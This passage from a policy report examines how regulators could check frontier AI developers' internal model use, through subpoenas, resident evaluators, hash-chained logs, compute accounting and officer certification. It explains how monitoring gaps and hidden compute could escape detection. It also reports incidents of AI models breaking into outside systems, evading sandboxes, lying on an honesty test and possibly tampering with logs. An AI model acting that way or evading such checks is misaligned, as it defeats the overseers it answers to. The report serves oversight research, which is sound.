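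The Attorney General can go further, using a power in California's Government Code that predates any AI law. It lets the head of a state department subpoena documents and witnesses on matters within the department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General doesn't have to wait for an injury or show probable cause, the standard for a criminal search. If a company refuses to comply, the Attorney General must ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The judge will mainly consider whether the state has authority to investigate the matter, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the documents are relevant. The director of the Office of Emergency Services might arguably qualify as a department head, but SB 53 gives the Office no enforcement role that would make such a subpoena an obvious step.

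A subpoena works best when the state already knows what to ask for. A company can answer, and a judge can enforce, a demand for "all records showing which employees had access to any unreleased model in March", but not a demand for "anything that shows a breach of the framework". Subpoenas are easier to draft after a public incident, because the state then knows where to look. A subpoena cannot produce a risk assessment that nobody wrote, although a company's admission that it has no such document may be the most useful evidence. It also does not let the state run its own tests on the model.

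New York's RAISE Act will add a registration requirement when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to keep a disclosure statement on file, and the office will publish a list of those developers.

Registration helps identify whom the law binds. The trading firm described earlier, which trains a very large model for its own use, can stay unnoticed in California. In New York, operating the model without a statement on file would itself be a breach. Anyone who learned of the model could check the public list, but someone would still have to learn of it first. Registration adds little for well-known developers, because New York already knows who they are.

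The office's power to add reporting requirements may matter more. If developers had to report when a new model passed a set number of internal users, officials would know which model to ask about and when it passed that number. New York's Attorney General, like California's, can subpoena companies over suspected illegality in their business. Together, such a rule and a subpoena would give New York nearly the same power over documents as the Commission has, though still no right to test models.

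### Warrants and closely regulated industries

Any American law that sent inspectors into a developer's offices would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so the owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the working area. The Supreme Court sided with Barlow, holding that the Occupational Safety and Health Act was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed inspections without a warrant in parts of a business that are closed to the public.

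The ruling is a limited obstacle to inspections. An inspector can get a warrant with specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that the agency chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Court did not require probable cause in the criminal sense. A plan to inspect every large frontier developer once a year, in random order, would probably qualify. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company beforehand, so the inspection can be a surprise.

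The Court also recognised an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that the government will inspect them. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a vehicle dismantler's yard, the Court set three conditions for inspections without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to this category, noting that it had only ever included four industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard.

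Frontier AI would have trouble joining that list today. A government could argue that the risk to the public is at least as great as with firearms, and California's definition of catastrophic risk would support that argument. But SB 53 is a transparency law that doesn't license developers, set technical standards for their work or provide for inspections, so a company that trains models in California has little reason to expect an inspector. A federal licensing law could change this, since the Court has accepted fairly recent regulation when it was thorough enough. Nuclear plant operators, for example, must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors office space and immediate access to the plant as a condition of their licences.

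*Patel* also matters for documents. The Court held that hotels must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a police demand for their guest registers before they can be penalised for refusing it. A developer could claim the same right if a state demanded its access logs on the spot. This would delay the handover, but not indefinitely.

For internal-use rules, the lack of a statute is a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. A judge can approve an inspection only if a law authorises one, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

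### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute, a capable government body that evaluates frontier models, has no statutory right to test them and gets access by agreement with developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps in both statutory access and controls on internal use.

Anthropic's recent decisions show how much depends on a company's consent. Martino Lena (2026) recounts in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, its chief executive committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Martino Lena allows that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but a regulator could not have dictated either one. Even if regulators had a right to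 test models before release, testing then would be too late for internal use, because staff may already have worked with the model for months.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models don't include entering premises, so the plan would need new legislation or the developers' agreement. For laboratories in California, it would probably also need American cooperation. Bede (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán* that on 1 December 2026 the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács also called for an international agreement on the safe development of AI.

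In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer and says most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress required companies to admit the evaluators, the law would have to satisfy *Barlow's* by requiring warrants, by falling under the exception for closely regulated industries, or by making access a condition of a licence.

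Resident evaluators would address the main weakness of the other powers, which is that an official has to know what to ask. An evaluator working in the building with an employee's access to internal systems could notice in March, without a tip-off, that 3,000 engineers had a new model, and ask when the safety committee had met. However, evaluators would need a right to see access permissions and the committee's minutes as well as the model. If the law only let them run tests, they might have no evidence of a breach.

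A team of four at each of ten developers would take 40people, a quarter of the staff that Pour Demain recommended for European supervision of general-purpose models, so the number looks manageable. Recruiting them would be harder, because the developers are hiring for the same skills. People who spend years beside the staff they supervise may also become reluctant to report them, which is a reason to rotate the teams.

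Martino Lena's main objection, which applies to every form of access, is that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms developers largely define for themselves. She cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model look much safer with the same results. An evaluator inside that company would see exactly how it scored the test, but might still not find that the scoring broke any rule.

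## Logs and computing records as evidence

When a developer gives 3,000 engineers a model that no committee has reviewed, the developer's systems record much of what follows, including permission changes, logins, the jobs the model starts, chip use and computing bills. Companies keep these records for purposes such as tracing faults and sharing out scarce chips, so many of them exist whether or not a law requires them. Before relying on a record, an official needs to know what it can establish, who wrote it and whether anyone could have changed it since.

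### What each record can establish

| Record | What it contains | What an official could learn from it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Who gained permission to use a model, who logged in, and when | Whether staff could use the model, how many did, and from what date | What they did with it |
| Agent action log | Each command, file change or message by a model working as an agent | What the model did, and with which permissions | Actions that bypassed the log |
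| Job schedule | Which jobs ran on which chips, for how long, under whose account | Whether a given model ran, and whether it started training runs | Staff choose the job names |
| Accelerator usage | How busy each AI chip was, with its memory use and temperature | The scale of use, and sometimes whether a chip was training a model | Which model ran, and why |
| Billing records | Chip-hours charged to a customer or an internal team | The scale of use over months | Little detail, and no outside invoice for chips the company owns |
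| Power data | Electricity drawn by a chip, a rack or a building | Whether the other records leave out something very large | Nearly everything else |

The most useful records for the skipped review are the access log and the committee's minutes. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set out in advance who may use an internal model and under what conditions, which would give an official precise terms to check the log against. If a framework specifies only "extensive" use, an official would also want chip records, because an access log shows how many people use the model but not how much computing their agents consume.

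It is harder to establish whether monitoring was on. An alert log with no entries for March could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor was off. If the monitor writes an entry every minute, even when it detects no problems, an official can tell which. An official could also compare the number of actions agents took with the number the monitor checked. If agents took 6 million actions in March and the monitor checked 4 million, a third went unmonitored. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 covers one such gap, in which agents with access to sensitive resources went unmonitored, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

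Outsiders usually learn of incidents during internal use only if the company describes them. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. An access log would show when the pause began, and an action log would show what the model had done before then, but the public has only OpenAI's account.

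### What makes a record usable as proof

A log is weak evidence until someone has stated exactly what claim it should support. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from financial auditing. Before anyone reads the records, whoever makes a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

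The claim "We followed our framework in March" fails this test. A claim that could pass is "Between 1 and 31 March, no more than 200 employees had access to any model that the safety committee had not assessed under version 3 of the framework." The relevant records would be the permission log and the committee's minutes, and a single unassessed model that 201 employees had access to would disprove the claim.

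Zhao's decision rule helps a regulator more than a company. A regulator can contradict a company's claim with one authenticated exception, even if other records are missing, whereas the company needs evidence that its records captured every relevant action to support the claim. However, Zhao accepts a missing entry as proof of a skipped review only if the record that should contain it is otherwise complete for the period. If the committee's minutes have gaps, the company's lawyers can argue that the committee met and someone lost the minutes.

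A record's value as evidence also depends on who writes it. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's own log shows that a user confirmed one such email in a chat window, so an auditor with only that log would wrongly conclude that the firm had complied. The server that issues formal approvals has none for that email, and the mail system shows that it was sent.

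A company can protect a log against later changes with a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a typical version:

1. The system gives each new entry the next number in a sequence. Entry 4,812 might record that all engineers gained access to a model at 09:14 on 9 March.
2. It feeds the entry, its number and the previous entry's hash into a function that returns a new hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different string.
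3. It stores the new hash beside the entry and uses it again when computing the hash of entry 4,813.
4. The company regularly deposits the latest hash somewhere outside its control, with the date and time.
5. To check the log, an examiner recomputes every hash from the first entry onwards and compares the results with the deposited copies.

If someone changes 9 March to 19 March, the hash of entry 4,812 no longer matches, and deleting the entry leaves a gap in the numbering. An administrator with full control could still rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash, which only the outside copy would expose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar design for robots, points out that the interval between deposits determines how much recent history someone could lose or replace unnoticed. For example, a company that deposits a hash every Friday could rewrite most of a week's entries.

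Linking hashes is an old and inexpensive technique. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work on timestamping by Haber and Stornetta, and cites Certificate Transparency, a public log of websites' security certificates, as a related system that already operates at internet scale. *NovaFabric* also uses RFC 3161, a standard under which an independent service certifies that a file existed at a certain time. The service receives only the file's hash, so it can't read the file. If the company runs the service itself, outsiders still have to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about logs that an operator keeps within its own systems.

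Timestamps may be most valuable for the committee's minutes. Suppose an investigator asks in September for the review of a model that staff began using in March. If the company deposited a hash of the signed review in March, it can prove that the document existed then and was not written in September and backdated. But unless companies have a duty to deposit hashes, the lack of a timestamp does not prove backdating, because an honest company might never have obtained one.

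None of these methods can recover an entry that was never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, protects the events that reach the recorder but expressly doesn't aim to ensure that all of them do. Comparing the log with a second record from a different source can reveal missing entries. If the code repository shows 900 changes by an agent and the agent's own log shows only 700, an official can ask why 200 are missing.

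Records must also still exist when investigators need them. A company may delete detailed logs after a few months to save space, long before the European Commission's five-year limit for fines expires. SB 53 has no retention rule for such logs, and a legal order to preserve documents usually arrives after a problem has become known. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to allow automatic logging, but according to Zhao, this requirement starts in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, so a developer's internal coding agent would often fall outside it.

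Finally, someone has to be able to read the logs. If a company's 3,000 engineers each run agents that take 2,000 actions a day, it produces 6 million log entries daily, many in formats that only its own staff understand. Outside auditors or evaluators could do some of this work. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. So qualified outside readers exist, although that exercise was a voluntary pilot.

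### What totals show about a cluster of 100,000 chips

An official who distrusts the detailed logs might start with the total amount of computing, which is harder to disguise. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the usual formula for this total, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed it achieves, the number of seconds and the number of chips.

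A cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that, would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in both state laws, would occupy the whole cluster for about 29 days, or a fifth of it for about 145 days.

A company would find it hard to hide a run of that size by leaving it off its list of jobs. If the run used the whole cluster, the list would account for none of the cluster's work for a month. If it used a fifth of the cluster, the list would account for only four-fifths of the work for nearly five months. Comparing declared jobs with available chip-hours in this way is called compute accounting.

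If the company used 1% of the cluster, or 1,000 chips, for undeclared work, those chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. That is too slow to train a new frontier model from scratch, but the chips could still run many agents. A model that uses 200 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word) needs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations per token. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 chips could produce a million tokens a second, enough for 10,000 agents working at 100 tokens a second each. Chips often run much less efficiently when generating text, but even at a tenth of that rate they could run 1,000 agents.

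An estimate of the cluster's total computation would not reveal them. If the official assumed that the chips ran at 41% of their peak speed when they actually ran at 40%, the estimate would be off by 2.5%, more than twice the hidden use. The real uncertainty is far larger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the share of peak speed achieved can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have tuned the software.

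Electricity use is an even rougher guide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts, which the power company would notice but could not distinguish from other industrial loads. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work could be consistent with a machine's total energy use. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because chips perform more operations per second in simpler number formats, which the hidden work could use. It fell to 0.059 under a set of restrictions that included letting the verifier re-run the declared work under known conditions. For the 10,000-chip cluster, that would still equal the full capacity of 590 chips.

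Totals can thus help show that a company did not secretly train a very large model, and they could help identify which companies the law covers. If the trading firm with a huge in-house model rents its chips, for example, the cloud provider's invoices would show computing on the scale of 10^26 operations. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each large customer's total twice a year. They add that providers would need to share information, since a customer could split its work among several.

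Computing totals, like electricity use, can't show purpose, because the same chips can do the same number of operations for very different ends. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Totals also can't show whether a committee reviewed a model beforehand, because the review doesn't change how much computing the model uses.

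### Research on verifying computing workloads

Shavit's 2023 proposal is an early and detailed plan for checking what AI chips do. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the training in the transcript would have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret supply. Shavit designed the plan for large training runs. It expressly excludes small runs and the use of models after training, and most internal use falls in the second category.

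Baker and colleagues extended the aim in 2025 from training models to running them as well. A verifier would check that declared jobs ran as described, partly by re-running samples of them, and then check that no large amount of chip time remained unexplained. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar method and calls it difficult, because re-running jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching secure processors to AI chips to issue "receipts" of what data a chip processed and how, without revealing the data.

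By 2026 researchers were testing parts of these plans, mostly whether they could distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, their program identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguised jobs. The method suits a cloud provider watching a customer. A developer that owns its machines controls the software that reads the counters, so the readings would be weak evidence without tamper-resistant hardware. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, finds that current chips offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and suggests timing and memory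 measurements as a complement.

Other researchers avoid the developer's software by measuring electricity with their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses a probe around a chip's power cables. In November, Kimpson extended the approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), first recording the current one chip drew during its declared work, then flagging readings that differed from that recording. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the verifier has to make the reference recording on the developer's chips. When about 5% of one part of the recording was secretly training, the detector could miss later hidden training without any sign that it was failing.

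Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the use of a single power meter for a whole building. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. A developer could hide from many of these short checks by varying the work in each cycle, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham acknowledge that other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the meter.

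These results are encouraging for a treaty that limits training, but less useful for internal-use rules. The experiments used simulated buildings or small numbers of chips. More importantly, they test whether chips are training a model, while a regulator checking a framework will often want to know which model the staff were running and whether anyone had reviewed it. A model would probably draw current in much the same way whether it was writing code for customers or for its developer. For now, an ordinary access log with a hash deposited outside the company would be better evidence of the skipped review than any of these instruments.

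### Objections to keeping and disclosing logs

Developers can object that logs contain trade secrets. A list of job names may reveal what a company's researchers are trying, and agent logs may include passages of private code. Much of this exposure is avoidable, since an official checking the limit of 200 users needs only dates, account numbers and a label for the model. For more sensitive material, Baker and colleagues suggest secure computers that run an agreed test on the data and release little more than a result such as "pass" or "fail". They warn that attackers could probably break current versions of this technology. A simpler option, borrowed from nuclear inspections, is for officials to read the records on site while the company's staff watch.

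Staff privacy is a harder problem. Access logs show when each employee worked, and conversations with a model can include personal matters. A company can replace names with codes and still let an official count users, though colleagues in a small team may recognise one another. It can also erase content while keeping proof that an event took place. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash chain covers a fingerprint of the content and the decision that followed, so an examiner can still check the chain after the company deletes old content.

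The burden of record-keeping depends on the kind of record. Rahman and Tajdari's counters add no measurable overhead, but the two researchers put the extra running time from a more detailed profiling tool at 1,200% to 5,300%. A one-hour job would then take 13 to 54 hours, which is too slow for daily work. Hashes take up almost no space, and Baker and colleagues expect the cost of storing data for verification to be small. Paying people to connect and interpret the logs of dozens of internal systems would probably cost more. A regulator could limit that expense by requiring full records only for a company's most capable models.

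The logs also need protection, because a thief could use them to find out where the most valuable models are and who can reach them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, accept that deeper access to technical records improves an audit but increases the security risk. Their options include different levels of access for different reviewers, a closed "clean room" for the most sensitive material, and limits on how long reviewers have access and how much they can retrieve. If the state held only the hashes and the company kept the logs, a break-in at the regulator would expose very little. AI agents with broad permissions may also interfere with monitoring records, so the company should keep at least one copy where no agent can change it.

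## Self-certification, signed statements and outside audits

Logs can show that a safety committee never met, but only if someone compares them with what the company promised. Under SB 53, the company makes that comparison itself. A legislature could go further by making the company declare that it had complied, making a named officer sign the declaration, or having an outsider check. The table shows how each arrangement would apply to the developer that gave 3,000 engineers a new model before its safety committee had met.

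| Arrangement | Example | Effect on the skipped review |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows rules it wrote | SB 53's framework duty | Skipping the review is a breach, but the company need not tell anyone |
| The company declares that it complied | A statement to a reporter, or a report published with a new model | A false declaration can be a second breach, but no individual answers for it |
| A named officer signs under personal liability | Certification of company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The officer has a strong reason to ask whether the committee met |
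| An outsider checks | A financial audit | The auditor can compare the access log with the minutes, if the company hands over both |

### The ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The words "comply with" turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. If the framework says that a committee will review any model before 200 employees use it, letting 200 employees use a model without that review breaks state law, even though the company set the threshold itself.

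The Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lied about its risks would break the law without facing the Act's fine.

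The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the head of research tells a spokesperson that the company reviewed the new model, and she repeats this to a reporter. She is sincere, but whether her statement was reasonable may depend on whether she had cause to doubt him and whether anyone looked at the minutes.

This exception protects only statements. A company that skips a review because it honestly misreads its framework has still failed to comply with that framework, although the misreading might reduce the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation.

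The ban is weakest where a company can stay silent. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow its framework. For a model it does not release, it only has to give the state the confidential summary of any assessment it made. The Act does not require a general declaration of compliance or an officer's signature.

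### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these provisions came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by not putting in place the safeguards that this rating required (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

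The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the High level for cybersecurity. The safeguards listed there include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developers' intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment". One of the listed risks is that a model might get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

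OpenAI interpreted the second column as a condition on the first, so a model with High cyber capability would need the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

The critics pointed out that the safeguards column contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the documents did not seem ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from April 2025, had already described cyber as the only category "that triggers safeguards against misalignment", ten months before anyone had a stake in how the framework was read.

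A second table in the framework also supports the critics' reading. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model with long-range autonomy reaches the High level in any category. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to models with that autonomy, it would add little to this requirement. OpenAI's reading is still defensible, because the reason the risk column gives for the safeguard is weaker for a model that can't act alone for long.

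The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that these could not rule it out, and that OpenAI's previous model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

There was less to dispute about the safeguards themselves. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but its monitors reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. The company acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework requires. If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI comes close to admitting that it broke its framework. It might still have a legal defence if a different document, such as its separate Frontier Governance Framework, counted under SB 53 at the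 time.

California's Attorney General could have asked a court to settle the matter. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, but the laws cited on its first page are older ones on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem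 every major AI lab has identified.

Nobody yet knows how a court would read an ambiguous framework under SB 53. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt developers, but they also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would help them.

### The same dispute over an unreleased model

The disputed safeguard governs internal use, but outsiders could argue about it only because OpenAI released the model. Their evidence was the published framework, Sam Altman's announcement of the High rating, and the system card, in which OpenAI described the limits of its internal monitoring. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own engineers, SB 53 would have required it to publish only the framework.

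If the quarterly summary had mentioned both the High rating and the after-the-fact monitoring, an official at the Office of Emergency Services might still have compared it with the framework and asked the Midas Project's question. But the summary is confidential, so no watchdog or rival lawyer could have checked it, and the office can't sue. If OpenAI had left out either fact, probably nobody outside the company would have asked.

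The episode also gives developers a reason to put less in writing. OpenAI drew criticism partly because its framework contained a specific safeguard and it openly acknowledged in its system card that it had fallen short. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, Anthropic avoided this exposure by publishing a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher writes that this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed policy stayed voluntary.

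Even a numerical limit does not always prevent a dispute. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the MASK honesty test. The company had set a limit of 50% a week earlier, but said it did not apply to coding models. Gallagher thinks a coding model may be riskier because it acts as an agent.

Developers also judge whether their models have reached the thresholds that trigger their own rules. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

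### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

One way to counter that pressure is to hold a particular person responsible for the declaration. The main American precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make two certifications.

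Section 302 applies to every annual and quarterly report. The officers certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, which are the procedures that bring important facts to their attention, and that they have evaluated whether those controls work. They must tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers. The SEC enforces this section through civil cases.

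Section 906 adds a shorter statement with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

For internal AI use, the part about controls would matter most. A chief executive who never asked about the safety committee could truthfully certify that he knew of no breach, but if the company had no procedure for telling him when a model passed 200 users, he could not truthfully certify that he had evaluated the controls. A version for AI developers might read: "Between 1 January and 31 March, no model had more than 200 internal users before the safety committee assessed it, except as listed below. I have evaluated the controls that would have told me of any exception."

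In many companies, managers sign similar statements for their superiors before the chief executive signs the final one. If the developer with 3,000 engineers did this, the head of research would have to sign a statement covering the rollout or explain why he couldn't. A refusal would alert the chief executive, and a false statement would be useful evidence later.

### Prosecutions and studies of certification

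Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. The best-known case concerned HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Its head, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, and several testified against him. He denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors can use a signature to show who took responsibility for a statement, but they need other evidence to show that the signer knew it was false.

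When prosecutors can prove that the signer knew a certification was false, they can usually also charge the underlying fraud, so the certification offence adds little. It might add more in AI, where skipping a safety review is not a crime and knowingly signing a false certificate might be the only offence prosecutors could charge.

Studies of the law's effects have had mixed results. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of almost 950 large companies to certify their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant stock-market reaction to the certifications. Either investors already knew which companies' accounts to trust, or they learned little from the certifications.

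Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but did more to improve their figures through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act changed many rules at once, so these changes can't be attributed to certification alone. An AI developer might make a similar substitution by limiting a new model to 199 users while each of them runs hundreds of agents.

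Officers' reports about their own controls have been unreliable. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had disclosed those weaknesses at the time. *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) found that outside auditors detected about three-quarters of the deficiencies that remained uncorrected, and that companies tended to rate them as less serious than the auditors did.

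Those findings suggest that an officer's signature works best when someone else tests the controls behind it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing frontier AI has to such an outside test is a series of reviews by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how it monitors internal use and reviews models before deploying them internally. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

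Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. They had only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

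A reviewer with this much access can judge whether a company's argument supports its conclusion and notice where the public version makes the company look better than it should. That is more than California's officials can do with a summary. But an audit of compliance requires the underlying records, because a reviewer can't confirm from the company's report alone that the monitors ran on a particular day or that a committee met before a rollout.

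METR had far more information for its next review, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so access may not explain the whole difference between them. Still, a regulator would want to know about a disagreement over a threshold.

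That access came with limits on what the public could see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

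Outside review can improve a company's own checks before the reviewer reaches any conclusion. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The July count seems to have been an honest mistake of the kind that SB 53's exception would probably protect, and an officer might have signed the same count in good faith.

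### Legal audit duties and internal audits

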